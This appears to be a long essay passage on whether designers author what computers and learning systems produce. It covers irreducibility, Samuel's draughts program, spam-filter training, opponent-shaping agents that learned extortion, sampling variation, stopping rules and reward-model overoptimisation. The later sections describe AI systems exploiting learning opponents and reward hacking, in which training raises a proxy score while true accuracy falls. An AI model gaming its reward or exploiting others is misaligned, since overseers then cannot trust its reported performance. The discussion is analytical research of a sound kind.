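Parts of the pattern do have shortcuts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* gives a formula for the eighth diagonal from the right-hand edge. That diagonal repeats every 32 steps, and any cell in it can be found with three tests of binary digits. But the middle column reaches a deeper diagonal at every step, and the paper also proves that the number of steps the diagonals take to repeat grows without limit. The formulas for individual diagonals therefore don't settle how the column behaves.

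Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all n of them. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) attempts a formal definition, treating irreducibility as relative to a model of computation as well as to the process. The idea is difficult to make precise, partly because trivial speedups are possible. A cell's state after two steps of Rule 30 depends on only five neighbouring cells, so one can work out all 32 cases in advance and then take the steps two at a time. This halves the number of steps, but few people would count it as a shortcut like Lucas's.

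Large conclusions can rest on a mistaken definition of irreducibility. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that any truly autonomous system must be undecidable in some respects. His formal definition calls a process irreducible only if the shortest program that produces its result is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program produces the result, and it may be tiny. Rule 30's program fits on one line and can run for a trillion steps, so Rule 30 fails the definition, as does every other process that takes far more steps than its program is long. The definition measures the length of a description, but if Rule 30 is hard to predict, the reason is its running time.

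A process can also be irreducible in its details but predictable on a larger scale. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) mentions automata whose coarse features researchers could predict, although they knew no shortcut for predicting individual cells. Studying coarse features has not revealed much about Rule 30.

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a large-scale pattern as weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. The irregular middle column of Rule 30 is weakly emergent as far as anyone knows, but Condrey's Rule 90 cell that stays white for ever is not, because symmetry explains it without simulation. Nothing in a cellular automaton suggests strong emergence, which would require the whole to have powers that its parts cannot account for.

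Bedau's definition suits Turing's argument better than surprise does. Rule 30's pattern surprised Wolfram only once, but it was no easier to derive afterwards. The drawback is that calling a pattern weakly emergent also means claiming that no shortcut exists for deriving the pattern. If someone found a shortcut for Rule 30, that would show its pattern was never weakly emergent.

### Whether working out consequences adds anything

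Despite these results, the designer can learn the outcome of any finite run by carrying it out, given enough time and memory. For example, she can find the millionth row of Rule 30 on an ordinary computer by filling in the trillion cells up to that row. The theorems rule out general methods for answering questions about runs of unlimited length, and irreducibility, where it holds, rules out shortcuts.

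A designer could run a copy of her program overnight and know by morning exactly what the original would do. Whether she has then foreseen the result depends partly on what "foreseen" means. She knows the result before the original runs, but she had to learn it from a machine, as anyone else with the program could have done. This makes it harder to argue that she had the result in mind when she wrote the instructions.

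A defender of the older view can reply that even an unforeseen result was already in the instructions. On the classical account, a statement is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities. A conclusion that follows from some premises rules out only what the premises already ruled out, so it adds no information. This reasoning implies that a computer adds nothing to its program, but also that mathematicians add nothing to their axioms. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

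Hintikka answered it by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information is based only on possibilities that are really consistent, and deduction never increases it. Surface information is also based on possibilities that contain a contradiction not yet found at the current level of analysis. When a proof brings in further objects and considers how they are related, much as Euclid draws extra lines in a diagram, it exposes hidden contradictions. This eliminates some of the apparent possibilities and increases surface information. A reasoner can't simply begin with the depth information, because in the standard logic of "all" and "some", no general method can sort the consistent possibilities from the others, for much the same reason that Checker can't exist.

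This explains well how deduction can be informative, but it doesn't cover every case. Arguments that use only "and", "or" and "not" bring in no new objects, so on Hintikka's measure they still add no information. Yet 300 yes-or-no statements can be true or false in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Learning which combinations are possible can be informative, for example when drawing up a school timetable.

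In Hintikka's terms, the ten entries of the busy beaver's table contain the number 47,176,870 as depth information, but it becomes surface information for a reader only after somebody runs the machine or does equivalent work. Turing was therefore right that working out consequences has value. It is less clear who should get the credit, because Radó posed the problem, Marxen and Buntrock devised the search that found the table, and computers carried out the steps.

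### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

People who run Rule 30 have no particular outcome to expect, but people who write a strong chess program can be fairly sure that it will beat an amateur, even though they don't know how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described this in 2008 as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes the remark and gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers could not predict what it would play on any given turn, only that it would try to win.

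Yudkowsky also distinguished this kind of unpredictability from that of random numbers. The moves of a program that picks legal moves at random are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's, but one can confidently predict that the program will lose. Deep Blue's programmers were confident in it because they knew it selected moves to win and had evidence that it selected them well.

Deep Blue's developers intended it to win and could reasonably foresee a win, but they did not foresee its particular moves and intended them only as means to the win. Lovelace, by contrast, knew the steps of her program for the Bernoulli numbers but not all the results. The question of whether a designer foresaw "the result" can therefore have one answer for the outcome and another for the way the machine reached it.

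Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof that people cannot predict the actions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

At most, this argument shows that nobody can predict all of the decisions. It may still be possible to predict nearly all of them, just as a beginner can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. Yampolskiy himself allows that statistical predictions could do better than chance. The same reasoning also applies to the beginner and the grandmaster, so it doesn't depend on anything special about machines.

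The proof also doesn't account for how someone might make the prediction. An amateur with a copy of Deep Blue and a fast enough computer could find out its every move in advance and play exactly as well, but most people would not say that he had become as good at chess. If a person's intelligence includes her equipment, a system is not smarter than someone who has a copy of it, so the proof doesn't apply to her. If her intelligence doesn't include her equipment, making the same decisions as the system is no evidence that she is equally smart, and the proof fails at that step. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, published two years later, lists the result as proven but not rigorously, with a query about the definition of "superhuman".

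Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make it impossible for AI to be completely safe. But safety depends on the results of a system's actions, and he accepts that people can often predict results without knowing the intermediate steps, as they do with physical processes without knowing about individual atoms. If a chess program can choose only from a correct list of legal moves, its designer can prove that it will never make an illegal one, even if she can't predict any of its moves. The proof is easy because the rules of chess are exact. Harm outside a game is much harder to define, and a designer who can't define it has nothing definite to prove, however well she can predict the system's actions.

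## The view that learning takes the result out of the designer's hands

Deep Blue's programmers could at least read the program they had written. Another argument against Lovelace's remark concerns learning systems, whose behaviour nobody wrote. Turing makes it at the end of his 1950 paper, where he considers how to program a computer to pass for a person in conversation. He estimates that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away, so he wants a quicker method.

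Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program might be fairly easy to write. The teacher would use rewards to make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments to make it less likely. Turing realised that this method conveys little information, since the pupil learns only about one fact from each reward or punishment. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess. The teacher would therefore also need to give the machine orders in a symbolic language.

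Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, programmers try to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this difference, he found it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

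Turing also answered the objection that a machine's rules of operation cannot change because they already describe how it will react to anything that happens to it. He agreed that those rules stay fixed, but said that learning changes other rules, which are more modest and temporary. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change while it stays the same. A defender of the older view can accept all this and reply that people still wrote the constitution. Turing had little evidence against that reply. He had taught one small child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

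### Wiener's warning

Ten years later Wiener had a better example: programs for draughts (checkers) that could clearly outplay their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He cited them as evidence against the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it, and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He concluded that these programs were no longer under their maker's complete control. People who had played against them reported originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted different features of a position. Wiener admitted that the list of features was rigid and that the programs were clumsy at finishing a won game.

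Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but only years after it mattered. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before he can stop the car. Wiener also compared the designer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. The designer may have an off switch but not know when to press it.

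Wiener also worried about machines that carry out the wrong purpose. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy gets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling his warehouses with bottles nobody will buy. He warned people to make sure that a machine has the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

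Both worries apply even to machines that do not learn. A factory that follows a fixed program can make too many bottles, and any fast machine can act before people understand what it is doing. Learning makes both problems worse because the designer no longer knows many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions. Someone reading the factory's fixed program might notice that it never checks how many bottles have been sold, but a learned policy may have no line of code where that check would appear.

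### What Samuel supplied and what his program learned

Wiener evidently had in mind the draughts program written by Samuel, who later rejected Wiener's conclusions. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) explains how it worked. The program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves and as many as twenty when there were captures to follow. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. Since the search rarely reached the end of the game, the program scored each position where the search stopped. The score was a sum of numerical features of the position, each multiplied by a weight.

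Samuel supplied the rules, the look-ahead procedure and the list of features. The most important feature was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Others measured things like how freely the pieces could move. He had tried scoring positions without the usual concepts of the game, but none of those schemes worked. But he refused to give the program standard openings or other human advice on how to play, because he wanted to study learning.

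The program learned in two ways. One was to store positions together with the scores it had found by looking ahead. Suppose it had scored a position by looking three moves ahead, and in a later game met the same position at the end of another three-move search. By using the stored score, it could then look six moves ahead while searching only three.

The other way was to adjust the weights. The program played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during the game. It compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and changed the weights to bring the two closer together. Samuel did not specify how much most of the features mattered, or even whether they were good or bad. He reported that in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a program could learn to beat the person who wrote it.

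Samuel's program could beat him, but he acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that even a much improved version could not outplay the masters. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nevertheless gave the false impression that draughts was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

### Where Wiener and Samuel part

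Wiener and Samuel agreed about what the program had done. Samuel had written that he wanted learning to save programmers from specifying methods in "minute and exact detail", so he could hardly claim to have specified the method himself. Wiener knew that people had supplied the features and the goal.

Samuel had to tell his draughts program that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played "give-away" draughts, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. Samuel described the sign as in effect one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. His argument that a machine's intentions are the programmer's fits this sign well but fits the other weights badly, because he did not choose them and did not know what they should be.

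Samuel and Wiener disagree about whether choosing the goal is enough to keep control. In draughts it more or less is, since winning is exactly what the programmer wants and a bad game hurts nobody. Wiener was thinking of war. No country could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to use war games, and if their rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, maintained that the technology was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He could blame the people who wrote the rules of the war game, and Wiener could agree, since his stories are about people who wish for the wrong thing. They would still disagree about how often people will choose the wrong goal and whether people will notice in time, and a draughts program can't settle either question.

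### Who fixes what in a modern training run

Samuel chose his features by hand. He knew of another approach, which was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, but thought it was a long way from being practical. Most learning systems now work more like that. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, explain, neural networks can pick out useful patterns directly from raw data, so the designers don't have to list them. A typical training run goes like this:

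1. The designers choose an architecture, which is a formula for turning inputs into outputs. It contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which usually start at random values.
2. They choose the data and the objective.
3. The computer runs some of the data through the formula and uses the objective to measure the error.
4. For each parameter, it calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the error.
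5. An update rule, which the designers also choose, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that helps.
6. The computer repeats steps 3 to 5 until it meets a condition for stopping.

People choose everything on this list except the final parameter values, which determine what the trained system does. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, the designers do not fully choose the data either, because it depends on what the system happens to try. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for bringing a mug closer to the sink and penalized for breaking it.

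A spam filter with only two parameters shows how much this can leave open. It adds one weight to a message's score if the message mentions an invoice and another if it contains a link, and it throws out any message that scores more than 0.5. In the training data, every spam message has both features and should score 1, while every genuine message has neither and should score 0. After each spam message, the update rule raises both weights by a quarter of the error.

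Suppose the weights start at 0.8 for invoices and 0 for links. A spam message scores 0.8, so the error is 0.2 and both weights rise by 0.05, to 0.85 and 0.05. The next one scores 0.9, and the weights rise by 0.025. The error halves each time, and the weights approach 0.9 and 0.1. Genuine messages score 0 whatever the weights are, so they change nothing. If the weights start the other way round, they end up the other way round:

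| | Starting weights (invoice, link) | Final weights (invoice, link) | Score for training spam | Score for training non-spam | Score for a new message with an invoice and no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 (thrown out) |
| Filter B | 0, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 (kept) |

Both filters fit the training data perfectly, and the designer chose the same architecture, data, objective and update rule for both. Yet one throws out a genuine bill and the other delivers it. If a random seed set the starting weights, the specification determined which filter she got, but she did not choose that filter in any ordinary sense.

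She could easily have prevented the problem here by training on one more message, a genuine one with an invoice but no link. Only one pair of weights would then fit every message, 0 for invoices and 1 for links. But she would have had to think of that kind of message first. Two features allow only four kinds of message, but thirty allow more than a billion. She could also have predicted the result by noticing that the two weights always rise by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes, but nobody can do the equivalent for all the parameters of a large language model.

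### Strategies that nobody programmed

The two filters learned rules that a person could have written in a minute. Some game theory experiments are more interesting because the systems arrived at strategies that people had considered important discoveries. The experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores −1, and if both defect, each scores −2. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other player scores −3. In a single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can do better with a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the opponent's last move.

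In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on the repeated game. Each agent's strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Ordinary agents adjusted these probabilities to improve their own scores while treating the opponent's strategy as fixed. They learned to defect and averaged −1.98 a round.

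The new method, LOLA, changed what each agent tried to improve. An ordinary agent changes its strategy θ₁ to raise its expected score V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ is its opponent's strategy. A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can gain by influencing what its opponent learns. For example, answering defection with defection gives the opponent a reason to learn to cooperate.

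Foerster and colleagues report that two LOLA agents ended up playing tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for ordinary agents, and that the average score rose to −1.06. Each agent had access to the other's exact strategy and could calculate its expected score exactly. When the agents had to estimate the effects of their changes from sample games, the probability of tit-for-tat fell to 66.4 percent. Nobody had written tit-for-tat into the program, and Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers were surprised to see it.

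Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, went further with a system called M-FOS, which treats each repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each one, it takes both players' strategies as input and chooses its own strategy for the next, to maximize its total score over a hundred games. Unlike LOLA, it has no built-in model of how its opponent learns.

When M-FOS played an opponent that always found the best reply to M-FOS's next strategy, it came close to zero-determinant extortion, a type of strategy that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson had described only in 2012. The extortioner ties the two players' scores together so that the opponent still does best by cooperating, but the extortioner gets most of the benefit. M-FOS averaged −0.71, better than the −1 each player gets when both always cooperate.

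Ordinary learners did even worse against M-FOS. It played tit-for-tat until they were cooperating, then switched back and forth between something like extortion and plain defection. It averaged −0.51 and they averaged −2.14, although they could have guaranteed themselves at least −2 by always defecting. They were adjusting their strategies in small steps and never caught up with its changes.

Dharna and colleagues remark that a machine might have been the first to find extortion if events had gone slightly differently. That is plausible, but someone would still have had to recognise it. Lu and colleagues identified the strategy by the nearly straight-line relation between the two players' scores, which they knew to look for because Press and Dyson had explained it. The experiments do show that a learning system can reach a strategy without copying it. These agents learned without any text,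 whereas a language model that recommends tit-for-tat was probably trained on descriptions of it.

### Is choosing the objective and the data still authorship?

A defender of the older view can reply that people chose everything that mattered in these experiments. The researchers set the scores, decided that a strategy would consist of five probabilities, and invented the learning rules. If each probability has to be 0 or 1, there are only 32 possible strategies, and tit-for-tat is one of them. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) attributes LOLA's cooperation to "the appropriate learning rule", which people wrote.

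The M-FOS results also support this reply. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents against ordinary learners at first, then gradually introduced other M-FOS agents. The agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. The same method and scoring led to exploitation with one set of training partners and cooperation with another, and people chose the partners.

But people can determine a result without intending it, as Bloch did with his crash. The same could happen to someone who chose the LOLA rule to produce cooperation. The rule assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet, and *COLA* (2022) describes the behaviour that follows as "arrogant". In the prisoner's dilemma the agents cooperated anyway. Lu and colleagues then tried LOLA on the game of chicken, in which two players drive at each other and each loses 100 points if neither swerves.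 Each LOLA agent drove straight ahead to make the other swerve, and they averaged −85.96 points.

So the designers' claim to authorship is stronger for some parts of a result than for others. Foerster and colleagues wanted agents that could learn to reciprocate and designed a rule to encourage it, so they deserve credit for the cooperation. They have less claim to the particular strategy, just as Deep Blue's programmers have less claim to its moves than to its victory. The claim is weakest where designers neither wanted the behaviour nor knew that their choices would lead to it. They may still be responsible for that behaviour, but it is odd to call them its authors.

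A better comparison may be with animal breeding. Turing made a similar one when he likened the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. A breeder can get faster dogs over time by choosing which ones have puppies, without designing their legs. The designers of a learning system likewise have substantial control, because they can change the objective, add data, test the result, train it again or refuse to release it. The spam filter's designer would use this control to stop the filter from blocking genuine bills.

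It works less well for behaviour that nobody thinks to test. Designers also cannot assume that a change to the training data will affect only its own subject, since narrow training can cause bad behaviour elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wiener's point about time applies here too. A company can test a system for months before releasing it, but if the system then acts faster than people can check, they will often discover what it has learned only after it has acted.

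## What chance and stopping rules contribute to a result

The designer of the two-weight spam filter could have ended up with either version of it, depending on the random numbers that set its starting weights. This suggests a quick answer to Lovelace: let a machine make some of its choices by chance, and its results no longer come entirely from its designer. To see how far that answer goes, it helps to write down everything that a result depends on:

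result = F(program, data, seed, stopping rule)

F here means running the program. The seed starts the "random" choices. The stopping rule is the condition that ends the process, and so determines which state counts as the result.

Suppose a teacher has a program that picks a pupil to answer a question. Its data is a class list numbered from 0 to 15. To get each new number, the program multiplies the previous one by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. The seed is 1, the program stops after three numbers, and the last pupil picked has to answer.

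| What the teacher changes | Numbers drawn | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8, 11, 10 | Pupil 10 |
| Program: add 5 instead of 3 | 10, 7, 8 | Pupil 8 |
| Data: use another class's list | 8, 11, 10 | Pupil 10 in the other class |
| Seed: start from 2 | 13, 4, 7 | Pupil 7 |
| Stopping rule: stop at the first number below 8 | 8, 11, 10, 5 | Pupil 5 |

If the teacher changes nothing, pupil 10 has to answer every day. If she draws the seed from a hat and fixes everything else, each pupil has a one in sixteen chance of having to answer, so she has specified the odds but not the result. Under the stopping rule in the last row, pupils 8 to 15 never have to answer, whatever the seed.

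Turing considered a machine that uses real chance in place of a seed. One of its instructions might be to throw a die and store the number. He noted that people sometimes credited such a machine with free will, a phrase he would not use himself. He added that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since a machine without one could get a similar effect by basing its choices on the digits of π.

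The remark about π makes it hard to believe that chance turns a machine into an originator. Suppose two chess programs sometimes have to choose between moves they rate equally. If one throws a die, the other uses the next digit of π, and they happen to play the same brilliant game, it would be strange to say that only the first originated its game. The die does refute the literal version of Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. But a die has no connection with chess and would have settled a choice between two blunders in the same way, so it weakens the designer's claim to the move without giving anyone else a better one.

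Evolution produced eyes and wings from random mutations, but it also needed natural selection to keep the useful ones. In a computer program, the method for choosing which results to keep plays the same role.

### Why a language model's answers vary

Language models normally involve chance too. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

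pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first has a probability of 67 percent at a temperature of 1, but 87 percent at 0.5 and only 51 percent at 2. At a temperature of zero the formula no longer works, and the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

At a temperature of zero, a model makes no random draws, so the same question should always get the same answer. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reported that a large model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 said "New York City".

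The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. When a model is answering questions, the order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which depends on how many other people are using it. Many engineers thought the order varied because parts of a processor finished their work at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause when a model is answering questions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

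The researchers rewrote the routines so that they always add in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26.

So the result also depended on other people's traffic, which neither the designers nor the user had chosen. But nobody would credit those people with the word "Queens". They affected which answer appeared much as the die affected the chess move.

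### A program that prints every sentence

A program of a few lines can print every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with strings of one character, then two, and so on. Given enough time, it will print every true sentence that can be spelled with those 27 symbols, including answers to questions nobody has thought of yet. It will print "prime numbers go on for ever", which Euclid proved, and also the false sentence "prime numbers end at seventy", which is the same length.

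Each of these sentences has 28 characters. There are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, strings of that length, and a program printing a billion of them a second would need nearly 4 × 10²³ years to print them all. Singling out one string takes about 133 bits of information, or 133 answers to yes-or-no questions. The position of Euclid's result in the list would be a number of about 41 digits, and giving it would take as much information as the sentence itself. All the information therefore comes from the choice of where to stop, and none from the list.

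The simplest rule is to stop when the machine produces "prime numbers go on for ever". Whoever writes this rule already has the sentence, and the machine only returns it, which fits the oldest view of computers.

Another stopping rule would be to run through strings in a formal language such as Lean and stop when a proof checker accepts one as a proof that there are infinitely many primes. The programmer has to state the theorem and provide the checker, but she doesn't need to know how the proof goes, or even that one exists. If none exists, the program will never stop, and there is no general method for finding this out in advance. The checker is a verifier, a procedure that recognises a correct answer without containing it.

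A stopping rule can contain the answer or only a way of checking for it. Suppose a program counts up from 2, looking for a factor of 54,173,879. If the rule is "stop at 6,841", its author has supplied the answer. If the rule is "stop at the first number that divides 54,173,879 exactly", the program stops at the same place, but the author only had to know what division is, and nobody had the answer until the program ran.

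The second rule also fixes the answer, because the program could have stopped only at 6,841. Euclid's axioms likewise fix theorems he never proved, but nobody says he supplied those theorems.

We can't always tell from a rule what its author knew. A website usually stores a scrambled version of a password, which lets it recognise the right password without anyone being able to read the password from what is stored. This looks like a verifier, but somebody had to type the password to make the scrambled version. The relevant question is whether the author could have written the rule without having the answer.

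A rule can also contain part of an answer. A rule that the string must begin with "prime numbers" and a space supplies 14 of the 28 characters, and therefore half of the 133 bits. In real cases, designers often give a search hints about where to look, and their share in the result grows with each hint.

The list-printing program is not a good mathematician. If it ever reached a proof, the proof would be new and the program would have found it, but only after printing every shorter string of nonsense. The program would have supplied the result only in a weak sense, well short of originating it. A better searcher would have to propose sensible candidates early.

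### Trying again

Language models propose sensible candidates, and people can make up for a low success rate by asking many times. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.001, that chance is about 10 percent after 100 tries, 63 percent after 1,000 and 95 percent after 3,000. A designer who tests her system 100 times will therefore probably miss a result that at least one of its first few thousand users is almost certain to get.

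*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the effect of repeated tries by giving mathematical word problems to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 percent of the problems with 100 tries per problem, and to 98.44 percent with 10,000. The model hadn't changed, so one could say it was able to solve nearly all the problems from the start. But a user who gets 10,000 answers to one problem still has to find the right one. The usual methods are to take the most common answer or the one a second model scores highest, and neither improved much beyond about 100 tries.

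A checker that makes mistakes can make a search unreliable. Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. A thousand tries will give about one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass. Someone who stops at the first answer to pass will be wrong about ten times out of eleven, and allowing more tries won't change that. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises people who use automated checks for safety decisions to remeasure the checker's error rate whenever they change the model that produces the answers, and not to assume that a majority vote among several model judges will converge on the truth.

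### Stopping when the numbers look good

Statisticians have long known that a stopping rule can produce a finding even when there is no effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher compares patients who took it with patients who didn't. By convention, she calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 percent of the time. If she tests once, at the end of the trial, she has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. But she may be tempted to test repeatedly as the data comes in and stop as soon as the result is significant.

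In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated testing of accumulating data affects the chance of a significant result, for example within the first 50 tests. They found that the danger becomes serious quite soon. McPherson published a two-page version for doctors in 1974, and *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports his finding that ten looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive from 5 percent to nearly 20 percent. Ten separate experiments would raise it to 40 percent, but here each look includes the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. A researcher who could keep adding patients and testing forever would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

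The drug, patients and test are the same as in an honest trial, but the different stopping rule has quadrupled the rate at which useless drugs appear to work. This can happen even if the researcher hasn't falsified or misread anything.

Not every statistician accepts that the stopping rule should affect how we interpret the data. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by Armitage, argued that error rates of this kind are the wrong tool for interpreting an experiment. He preferred the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails. If the plan was to toss it twelve times, a fair coin has a 7.3 percent chance of giving three or fewer tails. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, a fair coin has a 3.3 percent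 chance of needing at least twelve tosses. The same tosses are therefore significant at the 5 percent level under the second plan but not the first, which seems odd because the plan can't have affected the coin.

This is a good objection to treating the 5 percent line as a measure of evidence, but repeated looks are still a problem for anyone who uses the line, as people who approve drugs generally do. Their usual remedy is to ask for stronger evidence at each look. McPherson calculated that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07 percent brings the overall rate back to 5 percent. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a more flexible method, in which researchers decide in advance how quickly they will use up the 5 percent as information accumulates. They can then look at the data whenever they like. DeMets and Lan developed the method after a trial of the heart drug propranolol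 stopped almost a year early, at the sixth of seven planned looks. The trial's monitoring board had met according to the calendar, but the older method assumed equal amounts of new data between looks.

### Training for too long

The stopping point matters even more in training, because it determines what kind of system results. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Its score only approximates what people want, so as training raises the score, the true quality of the answers may rise for a while and then fall.

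Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Since it would have been too expensive to keep asking people, they let one large reward model, which they called the gold model, play the part of the public. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models as proxies, then optimised against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. In one method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then followed the formula

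R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model.

The curve rises until d = α/2β and then falls, returning to its starting level at d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best stopping point is d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but with a slightly different formula. Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

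Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute the decline in best-of-n to the same cause as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the proxy overrates the winner. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the true score changes direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because it still ranks them correctly.

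More data about people's preferences allows more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score reachable with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the score were exactly proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40 percent.

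The best point to stop training can come very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a 476-step run that trained a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy score rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 percent to 33 percent. By the end, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and it was much less accurate than before training. Stopping the run at step 15 would have produced a noticeably different system from the same program, data and seed.

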